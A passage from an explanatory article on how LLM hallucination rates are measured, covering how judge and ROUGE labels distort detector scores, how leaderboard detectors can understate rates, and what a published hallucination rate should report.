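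Poor labels also affect research on detection methods, because researchers score the methods against those labels. On one set of questions, a detector based on how improbable the model found its own words scored 0.85 against ROUGE labels and 0.58 against the judge's labels, where guessing would score 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it calculates that figure by dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, which is still large. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy was less affected, falling on average from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and rising slightly for a Llama model.

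Some detectors may have learned little more than answer length. Simple length measures did as well as several more complex methods, partly because ROUGE penalizes long answers.

Bang and colleagues checked their own judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and found it was about 96% accurate at deciding whether an answer was correct. That is accurate enough to compare models that get 27% and 85% of their attempted answers wrong, but not models that get 3% and 4% wrong.

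Vectara's leaderboard reports low hallucination rates. With 7,700 articles, chance would move a rate of 3.3% by only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, but the detector's mistakes could move it much further. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a third-party table of results from March 2026, lists a Vectara detector that wrongly flagged no answers but found only 26.9% of the hallucinated ones. Another detector, RT4CHART, found 71.8%, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

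If a fifth of a model's answers were hallucinated, the first detector would report a rate of about 5% and the second about 17%. Wizwand doesn't specify which version of Vectara's detector it lists, so these figures shouldn't be used to correct the leaderboard. But they show that a detector with few false alarms can still greatly understate a model's hallucination rate.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and other researchers at Vectara also cite the limitations of current detectors as a reason for a new approach, in which a language model judges summaries using human-annotated examples. This should help detect errors that resemble the examples. To help with overgeneralizations, the examples would have to include claims like output D, and the annotators would have to agree that D is a hallucination.

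### What a reported rate needs to state

Liu and colleagues' list for benchmark designers, described earlier, covers the standard of truth, what the model could see and which source wins a conflict. A published rate also needs the following information before anyone can compare it with another:

- **Which errors count.** The report should state whether true but unsupported additions, overgeneralizations and bad inferences are included, and give a count for each type.
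- **The unit.** A rate per claim can't be compared with a rate per answer unless readers also know how many claims the answers contain.
- **All the outcomes.** Counts of right, wrong, partial and declined answers let readers calculate the rate with any denominator.
- **The conditions.** These include the prompt, the version of the test, any search tools and the model's settings. Claude Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience is 67, 65 or 64, depending on the setting.
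- **The labelling.** A report should say who or what labelled the answers, and how often those labels matched human judgment on the same kinds of error.

A report based on *HalluLens*, for example, could state that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 53% of 5,000 short questions correctly, gave wrong or unverifiable answers to 43% and declined 4%, with Wikipedia as the reference and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. This is longer than "GPT-4o hallucinates 45% of the time", but readers could use it to calculate wrong or unverifiable answers as a share of all questions (43%), of questions the model attempted (45%) or of questions it didn't answer correctly (91%). They still couldn't exclude reasoning failures, because *HalluLens* doesn't label wrong answers by cause.
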